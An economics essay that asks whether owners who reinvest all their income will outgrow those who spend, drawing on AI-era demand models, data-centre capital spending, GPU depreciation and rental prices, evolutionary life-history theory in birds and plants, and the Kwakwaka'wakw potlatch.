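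The result depends heavily on satiation. If cheaper goods doubled baseline spending to 76, output would be 99, almost the same as before. The result also depends on the assumption that nobody invests the income owners do not spend. Imas drops that assumption in a second example, where investment starts at 15% of output and would have to exceed 50% to keep output at 100. Normally, surplus savings push interest rates down until firms borrow and invest them. If something stops rates from falling far enough, output sinks to about 37.

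Falling prices make such a floor a bigger obstacle. In 2025 a short-term Chinese interest rate averaged 1.7%, but prices across the economy fell by 1%, so borrowing at that rate cost about 2.7% in real terms. Imas considers investment above 50% of output unrealistic without many more profitable projects. China's investment came close to that, peaking at 46.6% of output, although the IMF now expects decreasing returns to investment to slow the country's growth.

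Imas himself thinks output is unlikely to fall outright, because people have kept finding new things to want, automation would probably take time, and governments would respond before the economy shrank. He recommends a public investment fund that pays dividends to every citizen, which would give people without wages money to spend.

A satiated owner and a pure reinvestor both consume little, but they have opposite effects on demand. The satiated owner on the island has no reason to build another net. The pure reinvestor spends every dollar he earns on machines, so the makers of those machines earn revenue. Imas's model is therefore a strong objection to hoarding but a weak one to reinvestment, at least once machines can make other machines as well as fish.

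Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which automation harms the economy because people save too little. Young people save out of their wages, and those savings pay for the next generation's machines. When longer-lasting software replaces programmers, wages fall, so young people save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level as the capital stock shrinks by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off, so reinvestors would remedy the problem in that economy.

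### A boom that may outlast its prices

Savings never lie idle in the model of Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, because the interest rate can fall as far as it needs to. Owners enjoy wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, so they save more as they grow richer. If their wealth is steady, they will hold it at this rate of interest:

interest rate = impatience ÷ (1 + taste for wealth × wealth)

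With impatience at 4%, owners require a 4% return when they have almost no wealth and a 2% return once taste times wealth reaches one. AI shifts income from workers to owners, and as owners accumulate more capital they accept a lower return, which makes more machines worth keeping. Because of this feedback, the economy can settle with either little AI capital or a lot.

A period of excessive optimism might move the economy from the first condition to the second, high-capital one, but investors who judge returns correctly will not. Optimism raises share prices, which encourages firms to build. If investors recognize their mistake after firms have built enough, share prices fall and owners bear the loss, but the economy stays in the high-capital condition. If they recognize it too early, the economy returns to where it began. Workers earn higher wages in the high-capital condition, although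 they receive a smaller share of income.

Caballero's model shows that heavy saving can support a larger capital stock instead of causing a slump. The model is weaker evidence for endless reinvestment, because in both outcomes capital stops growing and owners consume all their net income. A pure reinvestor, by contrast, would keep buying capital after everyone else had stopped.

### What the data centres must earn

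The AI boom tests how willing investors are to build ahead of demand. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital goods in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts put the total at $755 billion for 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate $1,090 billion for 2027 and ask what would make this spending worthwhile.

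They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Spending of $155 billion a year would then maintain a stock of $620 billion. The five firms' spending of $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027 replaces what wears out and raises the stock to about $1,670 billion, 2.7 times its former size. In their model, a firm that invests sensibly holds capital in proportion to its productivity, so the spending makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has also risen 2.7-fold.

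Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a return of 15% a year on top of the 25% lost to depreciation. The enlarged capital stock must therefore earn 40% of its value each year before depreciation, or about $670 billion, compared with about $250 billion for the old stock. They warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with the spending.

Wachter and Wachter infer managers' beliefs from their spending, so the calculation cannot show that the customers will appear. They acknowledge that managers may be as mistaken as those who laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Several firms may also be building for the same customers, each expecting to win them. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each firm, the required rise in productivity ranges from twofold at Amazon to sixfold at Oracle.

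Those customers can be firms instead of households, such as a chip designer that pays for AI to improve its chips. In von Neumann's economy, firms can keep selling to other firms forever. In practice, lenders expect interest, and most shareholders want money that they can eventually spend. If they lost patience, the orders would stop, and the Chinese electronics makers would lose the demand behind their boom. Reuters quotes an economist at CITIC Bank International who already lists a slowdown in data-centre investment among the risks to Chinese profits.

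### Who loses when demand is weak

Weak demand hurts both reinvestors and spenders, because idle factories lower the return for everyone who owns them. Reinvestors still gain on spenders, but more slowly, as they do when workers are scarce.

The spender also gains no advantage by supplying the missing demand, because his purchases raise the revenue of firms in general and he receives only his part of the gain. In Imas's example after automation, each extra dollar of spending raises owners' combined income by about $1.24, so someone who owns 1% of the capital gets back little more than a cent. A dollar spent on a new machine supports demand just as well, and it leaves the buyer with a machine. A fall in share prices like the one Caballero describes also does little to favour the spender. It lowers the value of both owners' holdings by the same percentage, though the reinvestor gets fewer shares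 for his money if he buys while prices are high.

The reinvestor can fall behind if he keeps putting his income into a crowded industry. Suppose he and a spender each own solar factories worth 100 and earn 20. The reinvestor spends the whole 20 on more solar factories, while the spender consumes 5 and invests 15 in another industry. If a glut then halves the value of solar factories, the reinvestor has 60 and the spender has 65. The reinvestor falls behind because he chose a worse investment, and he could have avoided this without consuming anything by investing his 20 in the other industry. Jinko Holdings has begun to diversify in this way. In the third quarter of 2026, it and its co-investors put about 330 million yuan into semiconductors, AI, energy storage and other new technologies.

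## Buying computers that will soon be obsolete

An owner can pick the right industry and still lose money by buying too early. This risk is greater for computers than for most machines, because a better computer usually becomes available at the same price within a few years. Someone who immediately spends all their income on computers could therefore grow more slowly than someone who holds back.

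### When waiting finishes the job sooner

In 1999 five astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when it pays to hold back. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, imagined a researcher with a fixed budget and one long calculation to run. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. If the calculation would take T years on today's computer, a researcher who waits t years before buying one gets the answer after this many years:

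total time = t + T × 2^(−t/1.5)

The first term is the wait and the second is the running time on the faster machine. For a job that would take ten years today:

| Years of waiting | Years of running | Years until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 10.0 |

A researcher who did nothing for almost ten years would tie with one who started immediately.

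Waiting a day longer costs a day, but it also shortens the run. The running time shrinks at a rate of ln 2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.46 a year, so waiting saves more than it costs as long as 0.46 × running time is greater than one. That is true while the run would take more than 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2 years. The researcher should buy the computer once the job has shrunk to that length, and should start at once if it is already shorter. Solving for t gives:

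best wait = 2.2 × ln(T ÷ 2.2)

The threshold is 1/g years, where g is the continuous rate at which computers improve. The astronomers' 18 months may have been optimistic even then, since Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* (2020) says easy improvements began to end in about 2000. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* applies the same reasoning to a developer who must finish training an AI model by a fixed date. With the cost-effectiveness of AI chips improving at 0.281 a year, the developer should start about 3.55 years before the deadline.

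### What a machine must earn

In the astronomers' example, the researcher gains nothing until the calculation is finished. An owner who rents out a computer earns money from the first day, and so must compare the rent with the machine's loss of value.

Suppose a computer costs $1,000, its price falls by 40% a year, and other investments return 10%. An owner who invests elsewhere has $1,100 after a year. An owner who buys the computer has a machine worth $600, so it must have earned $500, half its original price, for her to do as well. In general:

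required earnings in a year = value at the start × (return elsewhere + rate of loss of value)

The machine starts the second year worth $600, so it needs to earn only $300 that year. Counting machines gives the same answer. The owner who waited can buy 1.83 machines with $1,100, while the one who bought already has a machine and can buy another 0.83 if she has earned $500.

Caballero uses a version of this condition in his model of the AI boom. Capital must earn the sum of the interest rate and the depreciation rate, times the price investors pay for it. Faster obsolescence raises the required earnings and can eliminate the outcome in which the economy builds a lot of AI capital.

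### What AI chips have lost and earned

Old AI chips have lost most of their resale value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about building cheap AI systems from discarded hardware, tracked eBay prices for two Nvidia chips. By March 2026, the V100, released in 2018, cost $60, 99.4% less than at release. The A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2%. These declines average about 48% and 27% a year. If other investments return 10%, a new chip losing value at the V100's average rate would have to earn 58% of its price in the first year to match them, and one losing value at the A100's rate would have to earn 37%. The required first-year earnings may have been lower, because the paper finds that chips lose value faster as they age.

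Rents were high enough to clear these hurdles for people who bought at the right time. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, calculates what an H100, a newer Nvidia chip, earned for someone who bought it in late 2023. He puts its cost at $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and assumes that customers rent it 70% of the time. The table compares his estimates, after running costs, with the earnings needed at a 10% alternative return if the chip loses 40% of its value each year:

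| Year | Earned | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $20,000 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $12,000 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $7,200 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $4,300 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $2,600 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $1,600 |

The figures for the last three years are projections that assume the contract rent of March 2026. On these figures, the chip repaid its cost in about 17 months and would return about 48% a year over its life. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that whole data centres do even better, with revenues and profits that typically exceed the initial outlay after only a few quarters, and that older chips can move to less demanding tasks.

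Later buyers could expect to earn less. The H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, but the rate on one-year contracts had fallen to $1.70 an hour by October 2025. At that rate, and on Zeoli's other assumptions, a chip would earn about $8,000 a year, or 20% of its price if it still cost $40,000. Buying one would then beat a 10% return elsewhere only if the chip lost less than 10% of its value in a year.

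Rents then rose, with one-year contracts reaching $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most observers had expected rents for the H100 to fall because Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, computes much more cheaply. But demand for AI exceeded supply, and soaring memory prices made new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned purchases. From January to autumn, rents rose 35% for the H100 and 160% for its successor, the H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

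The shortage has interrupted obsolescence but not ended it. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) finds that the median advertised rent for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians are rough because the mix of chips and providers changes from month to month. Measures differ even for a single model. In mid-October 2026, the H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions and $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

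The prices of long leases hint at how fast the market expects rents to fall. If it expected them to fall by 18% a year, as they have for the A100, the fixed rent on a five-year lease should be about 30% lower than the rent on a one-year lease. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports a Chinese provider asking only 3.4% less for a five-year lease than another quote for a one-year lease. That suggests the provider expects the H100 to hold its value well, though no customer had yet signed.

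### The dispute over accounting lives

A firm that buys a chip depreciates it, which means spreading the cost as an expense over the years it expects to use the chip, usually in equal amounts. A longer assumed life therefore means higher reported profits now. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks the largest technology firms assume lives that are too long. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees, arguing that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

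Firms disagree about how long their servers will last. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, while Amazon shortened that of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports that Meta's change cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its profit. Outsiders have trouble checking these assumptions. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not list depreciation separately on their income statements.

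Evidence suggests that chips physically last longer than the one to three years some critics claim. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* traces the critics' figure to an anonymous Google engineer, but it also quotes Google's head of AI infrastructure, who says the company's own seven- and eight-year-old chips are still fully in use. Zeoli cites better evidence from an American supercomputing centre that had to replace only six cards while running 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, which is less than 1% a year for each model.

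The firms are therefore right that chips last, but a working chip can be worth very little, like the $60 V100. Rajgopal adds that a chip's survival does not show whether it was a good investment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta points out that the H100 was worth more in October 2026 than a year earlier. Feeley thinks the increase depends on a shortage that may not last, and that data centres short of electricity may scrap working chips to make room for more efficient ones.

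Zeoli's own criticism is more convincing than the argument about wear. He accepts a total life of six years but objects to equal annual charges, because chips earn most of their money early. Equal charges on his $40,000 chip would be $6,667 a year. A standard front-loaded method would charge about $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the sixth, which follows the chip's earnings much more closely. Equal charges make a fast-growing firm look more profitable, because most of its chips are new. By his estimate, depreciation equals 31% of the cash earned by a fleet that grows 50% a year, but 40% once the fleet stops growing.

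Understated depreciation also makes a spender fall further behind a reinvestor than he intends. Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $20,000 in its first year while losing 40% of its value. The owner's true income is $4,000, but if he depreciates the chip in equal amounts over six years, he reports a profit of $13,333. A spender who consumes a fifth of that profit spends $2,667, or two thirds of his true income. He believes he is reinvesting 80% of his income but is reinvesting only 33%, so his wealth grows by 3.3% instead of 8%. A pure reinvestor cannot make this mistake, since he spends nothing regardless of his reported profit.

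### What waiting costs

The largest cost of waiting is usually lost income. Someone who put off buying Zeoli's H100 for two years would have missed $50,300 in earnings. If the price had fallen by 40% a year, he would have saved $25,600 on the chip and earned $8,400 by investing his money at 10%. He would still have ended up $16,300 behind someone who bought immediately, even if she had not invested her earnings.

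Buyers also learn by using their machines. Microsoft says it raised the throughput of its Copilot AI services by more than 50% in one quarter, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*. The company's chief executive credits improvements in data-centre design, hardware, software and models. A firm without machines has less chance to discover such improvements, although it may be able to copy some later.

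Rivals may also take the best positions first. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that customers had already booked all the chip capacity due to come online before late summer. AI developers were renewing leases on old H100s instead of returning them to the market. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

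Developers seem to care more about what they lose by waiting than the waiting rule allows. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested Epoch AI's model on past training runs. The lengths of the runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper limits, but the data did not support the model's account of how researchers choose those lengths. A defender of the model replied that developers mostly weigh the gains from longer training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

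An early start secures a position only if latecomers cannot overtake. In 2006 Andrew Kennedy applied the waiting rule to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. Travellers who leave too soon may be overtaken by faster ships. If the voyage would take 10,000 years today and ships became 1% faster every year, the travellers should leave in about 460 years, when the journey would take 100. They would then arrive before anyone who left earlier. A chip buyer is better placed than an early space traveller, because she can rent out her chips and spend the income on faster machines.

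### Saving without buying machines

Someone who postpones buying a computer still has the money, and can hold bonds, land or shares in other businesses until computers are worth their price. The patient savers whom Trammell and Patel expect to own the most could do the same, instead of spending every dollar on machines as soon as they receive it.

Suppose machines earn 35% of their value each year but lose 40% to obsolescence, while other assets return 10%. Three owners start with $100 each. The first puts everything into machines, the second reinvests everything in other assets, and the third invests in other assets but consumes a fifth of his income. After ten years they have about $60, $259 and $216. The first owner is far behind the third, so obsolescence has reversed selection for immediate reinvestment in machines. But the second owner, who saved everything and waited to buy machines,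 is ahead of both, and his lead over the third keeps growing.

Such bad returns on machines are unlikely to last. If owners stop buying, machines become scarce and rents rise until buying is profitable again, much as H100 rents rose in 2026. One owner can wait by buying land instead, but a whole economy cannot, because the seller of the land then has to decide what to do with the money. If everyone tries to hold land instead of computers, land becomes more expensive and yields less. Once the return elsewhere has fallen from 10% to 3%, a machine that loses 40% of its value needs to earn only 43% rather than 50%. When returns have evened out, the wealth of machine owners and landowners grows at the same rate if they save the same share of their income.

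Faster AI progress could make chips obsolete sooner, so owners would have to replace more of their capital each year. If the price of a chip fell by 90% a year, the chip would have to earn its entire purchase price in the first year to match a 10% return elsewhere. An AI agent instructed to buy chips at any price could then quickly lose its fortune, while one free to buy other assets would buy chips only when rents were high enough.

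Rapid obsolescence is even more dangerous for an owner who treats all his rent as income. Of the $500 that the $1,000 computer must earn in its first year, $400 only replaces lost value. If the owner spends a fifth of the rent, he uses up his entire real income of $100, and his wealth stops growing. If he spends all of it, he is left with a machine worth $600 after one year and $78 after five.

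## Why birds raise fewer young than they could

A bird can leave more descendants by raising more young this year or by living to breed again. Reproductive effort is the share of its resources that it puts into current offspring rather than its own survival and growth. A bird that puts everything into this year's brood resembles an owner who puts all his income into expansion. Most birds hold something back, even though natural selection has had millions of years to favour those that don't. If they hold back because birds that put everything into one brood leave fewer descendants, the claim about wealth might fail for the same reason.

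### Great tits in Wytham Woods

In the 1940s the British ornithologist David Lack argued that food limits brood size, because parents can find only so much and each extra chick leaves less for the others. Birds that lay few eggs leave fewer descendants than birds that lay more, but birds that lay too many lose chicks to hunger. Selection should therefore favour the clutch size that produces the most surviving young.

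Blomquist (2007), in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*, contrasts Lack with the American ecologist LaMont Cole, who thought that restraint served the species because a species that wasted energy on unnecessary offspring would lose out to its competitors. Lack's explanation does not depend on a benefit to the species, and biologists came to prefer it during the 1960s.

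The great tits of Wytham Woods, near Oxford, are small songbirds that do not quite fit Lack's prediction. In 1987 Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins reported that these birds did better in the long term by laying fewer eggs than the number that produced the most young, so their long-term success had to depend on more than how many young left the nest.

One candidate is harm to the parents. Ricklefs (2000), in *Lack, Skutch, and Moreau*, criticizes Lack for judging success almost entirely by what happened in the nest. An invented example shows what this leaves out. Suppose a chick's chance of surviving to breed is 24%, minus one percentage point for every egg in the clutch. Suppose also that a pair can expect 1.4 of its two members to survive the year, minus 0.06 for every egg:

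| Eggs | Surviving young | Surviving parents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 2.12 |
| 9 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| 12 | 1.44 | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| 15 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 1.85 |

A clutch of twelve eggs produces the most young, but a clutch of nine leaves the most birds alive to breed the next year. By that second measure, a pair that lays twelve eggs does no better than a pair that lays six.

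This explanation may not be right for great tits, however. Boyce and Perrins concluded that the cost to adult survival was neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the birds' clutch size, which fitted better with a hedge against bad years, when large clutches suffer most. Great tits are still good evidence that producing as many young as possible can be a losing strategy, whether or not it wears the parents out.

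### Extra nestlings for kestrels

Observing wild birds can't show how much breeding harms the parents, because food supply affects both how many chicks they raise and whether they survive. A pair with plenty of prey nearby may raise six chicks and survive the winter, while a pair with little prey raises three and dies. Comparing the two could wrongly suggest that raising chicks keeps parents alive. Comparisons between rich and poor households have the same weakness, because the households may earn different returns.

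Serge Daan, Charlotte Deerenberg and Cor Dijkstra avoided this problem by changing how many chicks the parents had to raise. Deerenberg (1996), in *Parental energy and fitness costs in birds*, describes their work with 200 pairs of kestrels, which are small falcons, in the Netherlands between 1985 and 1990. They matched nests with similar laying dates and clutch sizes. When the chicks were about a week old, they moved two chicks from some nests to others and left a third group of nests unchanged. The parents accepted the added chicks and hunted longer each day to feed them.

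| | Two chicks removed | Number unchanged | Two chicks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young that left the nest | 2.95 | 4.61 | 6.35 |
| Parent's daily energy use (kilojoules) | 368 | 428 | 449 |
| Parents seen alive in the area a year later | 61% | 50% | 46% |
| Deaths within a year, among parents later found dead | 4 of 18 | 10 of 30 | 9 of 15 |

(The energy figures come from 25 parents measured in 1992.)

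Parents of enlarged broods raised more young than they otherwise would have, so food had not set a hard limit. But fewer of these parents were still around a year later. Missing birds might have moved away, so the researchers also examined 63 parents that members of the public had found freshly dead. Of those from the enlarged group, 60% had died before the end of the first winter, compared with 29% of those from the other two groups combined.

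Those percentages describe birds that people found dead, and the researchers used them to estimate yearly death rates. With only 15 cases in the enlarged group, the estimate is rough. Some birds took part more than once, but the pattern remained when the researchers counted each bird only once. They found no sign that birds from the three groups had gone to places that differed in how likely people were to report a dead bird.

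The extra deaths came long after the chicks had left. From June to October, 89% of the parents survived, with no difference between the groups. From November to March, an equation fitted to the data gives survival of 90% for parents with two chicks fewer, 76% for those with the usual number and 53% for those with two more. The cause is uncertain. Hard work may have weakened the birds' immune systems, leaving them vulnerable when food ran short, or it may have made them age faster. Parents of enlarged broods used only 22% more energy than those of reduced broods, but their estimated death rate was almost three times as high.

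A study that ended in October would have found no harm. Someone who judges a business during a boom can make the same mistake, because a firm that spends its last cash on a new factory may outgrow its rivals for years before a recession bankrupts it.

In other species, raising a large brood has more often reduced the number of young parents raise later than it has reduced their survival. Deerenberg cites several experiments in which parents of enlarged broods became less likely to raise a second brood. Experiments had linked larger broods to lower adult survival in only three species, including the kestrel, and the earlier ones could not tell whether missing parents had died or moved away.

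### What a surviving parent is worth

Whether restraint pays depends on how many extra offspring would make up for the loss of a parent. In 1954 Cole gave a surprisingly low answer. He compared an annual, which breeds once and dies, with a perennial that breeds every year and never dies. Offspring mature in one year, and none die before breeding. Each individual then leaves this many a year later:

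annual: offspring of the annual

perennial: offspring of the perennial + 1

An annual with 101 offspring multiplies as fast as an immortal perennial with 100, because the perennial itself also survives. Hughes (2017), in *Between semelparity and iteroparity*, quotes Cole's conclusion that becoming perennial is "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average litter size". This raised the puzzle of why so many plants and animals survive to breed again if immortality is worth only one extra offspring.

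Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, found the answer in the deaths that Cole had left out. Most seeds and chicks die young, so a newborn is worth much less than an established adult. Let juvenile survival be the chance that a newborn lives to breed, and adult survival the chance that a parent lives another year:

annual: offspring of the annual × juvenile survival

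perennial: offspring of the perennial × juvenile survival + adult survival

The two multiply equally fast when:

extra offspring needed = adult survival ÷ juvenile survival

The annual needs six more offspring than the perennial if 60% of adults and 10% of newborns survive, and 90 more if 90% of adults and 1% of newborns survive. Annuals do best where established plants are likely to die anyway, and many desert plants are annuals, according to course notes from Brown University. In *Fitness, Reproductive Value, and Cole's Result*, Gleeson (1987) treats both Cole's result and the correction as applications of a general theorem about reproductive value, which measures how much individuals of a given age can expect to contribute to future generations.

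The kestrel experiment is strong evidence that extra work kills kestrels, but the same reasoning shows that it does not establish that the lost parents outweigh the extra young. Adding two chicks to a nest produced 1.74 more young than usual. Judging by the dead birds, it also cut each parent's yearly survival from 67% to 40%, a loss of 0.53 adults per pair. If the young can breed after a year, selection then favors the larger brood only if more than 31% of the extra young live that long. Judging by the live birds, parents' survival fell only from 50% to 46%, and selection favors the larger brood if as few as 5% of the extra young survive the year.

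### When one all-out effort wins

Some species do put everything into a single attempt. *Life History Trade-Offs* (2020) gives the example of the sockeye salmon. 

The salmon hatches in an Alaskan stream, grows for several years in the ocean and then swims back to spawn. It lays hundreds of eggs and then dies. Few of its offspring will survive to breed, according to *Life History Trade-Offs*. A salmon that kept some energy in reserve would benefit only if it survived another journey, so the reserve would probably be worth less than the extra eggs it could have laid.

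Young (1990), in *Evolution of semelparity in Mount Kenya lobelias*, tested this kind of explanation on two giant plants. *Lobelia telekii* grows on dry slopes, flowers once after an estimated 40 to 60 years and dies. *Lobelia keniensis* grows in wetter places and flowers repeatedly. A plant that has a chance *s* of surviving from one flowering to the next can expect 1 + *s* + *s*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) flowerings. If the population is stable, flowering once is the better strategy only if the single flowering produces more than 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times the output of one flowering by a plant that flowers repeatedly.

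Young followed the repeat-flowering species for eight years. At a fairly dry site, 98.4% of the adults survived each year, but they flowered only about every 14 years, so their chance of reaching the next flowering was 80%. To match them, a plant that flowered once and died would have had to produce five times as much in that flowering as they did in each of theirs. The figure was 13 times at a wetter site and below three at a very dry one, though the estimate for the very dry site depends on only three deaths among 30 plants. The species that flowers once produces roughly three to five times as much per flowering as its relative. Flowering once would therefore do worse than repeat flowering at the wetter site, roughly break even at the fairly dry one and probably do better at the very dry one, which is where the species that flowers once lives.

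Rapid population growth also favours breeding only once, because young born now can start multiplying at once, so those born later count for less. If the population multiplies by a factor *g* between breeding seasons, a one-time breeder must produce 1 ÷ (1 − *s*/*g*) times as many young as a repeat breeder does each season, where *s* is the chance of surviving to breed again. When that chance is 90%, a one-time breeder needs ten times as many young in a stable population, but only 1.8 times as many in one that doubles between seasons.

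Many species fall between breeding once and breeding repeatedly. Hughes argues that these are the ends of a continuum, and lists plants that can do either depending on conditions. An owner can likewise expand quickly in good years and build up reserves in bad ones, without consuming more in either.

### Upkeep and consumption

A bird that eats instead of feeding another chick keeps itself alive to breed again. Its meal is more like a business owner's spending on repairs than his spending on holidays. A bird that puts everything into breeding is more like an owner who buys new machines with money he should have spent on maintaining the old ones.

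Suppose three owners each have 100 machines and earn enough in a year to buy 20 more. Upkeep costs as much as five machines and prevents ten from breaking down. The expander skips upkeep, buys 20 machines, loses ten and ends the year with 110. The careful reinvestor pays for upkeep, buys 15 and ends with 115. The spender also pays for upkeep but spends a fifth of what is left on himself, so he buys 12 and ends with 112. After ten years at these rates, the expander has 259 machines, the careful reinvestor 405 and the spender 311.

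Neglecting upkeep can therefore reverse selection for expansion, but selection still favors a reinvestor who maintains his machines and consumes nothing. His upkeep counts as reinvestment because it preserves productive assets. The kestrels' restraint is different from consumption because raising fewer young may leave them more descendants in the long run, while an owner who consumes ends up with fewer machines.

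Lack's limit on brood size arises because two parents can carry only so much food to a nest. It does not apply to most owners, since all except the very largest can keep investing without lowering their own returns.

The difference between adults and newborns also matters less for wealth. A new machine usually works as well as an old one from the day it is installed, so upkeep is worth paying for only if it costs less than the machines it saves. If preventing ten breakdowns cost as much as 12 machines, the expander would be right to let them break. Starting a business is more like raising a chick, because the new firm may not survive. If an established firm has a 90% chance of lasting the year and a new one has a 30% chance, an owner who sacrifices the old firm needs three new ones to replace it. He can avoid that risk by buying shares in established firms, but a kestrel has no way to acquire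 offspring that are already adults.

### Copies that start as adults

Restraint can also persist because selection has not had time to remove it. Bostrom notes that couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, and attributes this to preferences that evolved under different conditions. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, average nine children per woman. Today's small families are therefore weak evidence that restraint will last, and so is the fact that many owners now spend part of their income instead of reinvesting it.

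Software could remove the main advantage that adults have over newborns. Bostrom points out that AIs and uploads (computer emulations of human brains) could copy themselves almost instantly. Each copy would be identical to the original and would not have to grow up. Their numbers could double in days or less.

If an original and its copy each have a 60% chance of surviving the next month, the ratio of adult to juvenile survival is one, and Cole's original result applies again. An agent that makes 11 copies and shuts down does as well as one that makes ten and keeps running, unless a single fault can destroy all the copies at once. Keeping the original alive is worth exactly one copy, however long it might have lasted, so the agent largely lacks the kestrel's reason to avoid exhausting itself.

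But copies need computers to run on. Bostrom expects that unlimited copying would outpace economic growth and push average income down until frequent copying became impossible. An agent that makes a thousand copies of itself without buying another computer only splits the same income more ways, while a rival that makes no copies and buys a second computer doubles what it owns.

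## Spending that pays for itself, from potlatches to dividends

Spending on repairs preserves an owner's machines, while spending on a feast leaves him only the goodwill of his guests. But if the guests become his customers, lenders or allies, he may earn more on his remaining wealth and could outgrow a neighbour who never entertained anyone.

Let c be the fraction of income that an owner spends, and let the rate of return r depend on it:

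growth rate of wealth = (1 − c) × r(c)

The fortune of an owner who reinvests all income grows at r(0), the return earned with no spending. If r(0) is 10% and spending a tenth of income raises the return to 13%, the spender's fortune grows faster, at 0.9 × 13% = 11.7%. If the two owners start with equal fortunes, the spender holds about 85% of their combined wealth after a century, so spending of this kind reverses selection for reinvestment.

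The spender comes out ahead whenever r(c) is greater than r(0) ÷ (1 − c):

| Share of income spent | Return needed to match a reinvestor who earns 10% | Return needed to match a reinvestor who earns 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 100% |

Three extra percentage points are enough to justify the spending when the alternative return is 10%, since 0.9 × 13% is 11.7%, but not when it is 50%, since 0.9 × 53% is only 47.7%. In a fast-growing economy, a reputation therefore pays for itself only if it raises the owner's return in proportion to what he would otherwise earn, as it would if it let him put all his capital to better use.

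Even when the condition holds, someone who spends too much can fall behind the pure reinvestor. Suppose spending the first tenth of income raises the return from 10% to 13% and further spending adds nothing. Someone who spends 20% of income grows at 10.4%, faster than the pure reinvestor's 10%, but someone who spends 30% grows at only 9.1%. In this case, anyone who spends more than about 23% grows more slowly than the pure reinvestor.

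### Giving away blankets

The potlatch, a ceremony at which a chief distributed property to his guests, is the most famous example of people apparently getting ahead by giving things away. Peoples along the Pacific coast from southern Alaska to the Columbia River held potlatches in various forms. The best documented are those of the Kwakiutl, now called the Kwakwaka'wakw, who live on northern Vancouver Island and the mainland opposite. The anthropologist Franz Boas described them in 1897, in an account that *Banned Practice* (Willmore, 2022) reprints. Boas thought most observers had misunderstood the custom, and wrote that its underlying principle was "the interest-bearing investment of property".

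Potlatch hosts gave away food, canoes and above all woollen blankets, which served as money and were worth 50 cents each. A guest could not refuse a gift and had to return it later with interest. In the fiercest contests, hosts destroyed property instead of giving it away, burning blankets, oil and their own houses.

Boas explained how a boy of ten or twelve might start accumulating blankets. The boy borrows 100 blankets, for which he will owe 200 after a year. In June he gives all 100 away. When the recipients hold their own distributions, they give him three times as much, usually within a month, so he now has 300. He lends these out and has about 400 by the end of the year. After repaying the 200 he owes, he has about 200 left, having begun with none.

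Not everyone could do this at once, because each blanket the boy gained came from somebody else. Boas knew that the debts exceeded the blankets in existence many times over. Later anthropologists have also faulted him for confusing loans with potlatch gifts. People did lend blankets at interest to pay for potlatches, but a gift made at the potlatch itself called for a return of equal dignity, which nobody could calculate as a percentage.

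If giving only moved blankets around, the average host made no profit from it. But hosts also gave to gain rank. *The Potlatch as Fractional Reserve Banking* (Johnsen, 2016) reports that the southern Kwakiutl are said to have had exactly 658 numbered positions, and that a chief who gave less than his rivals sank in the order. One speaker at Fort Rupert warned his people that they were only one potlatch ahead of the neighbouring Koskimo, whereas their fathers had been four ahead.

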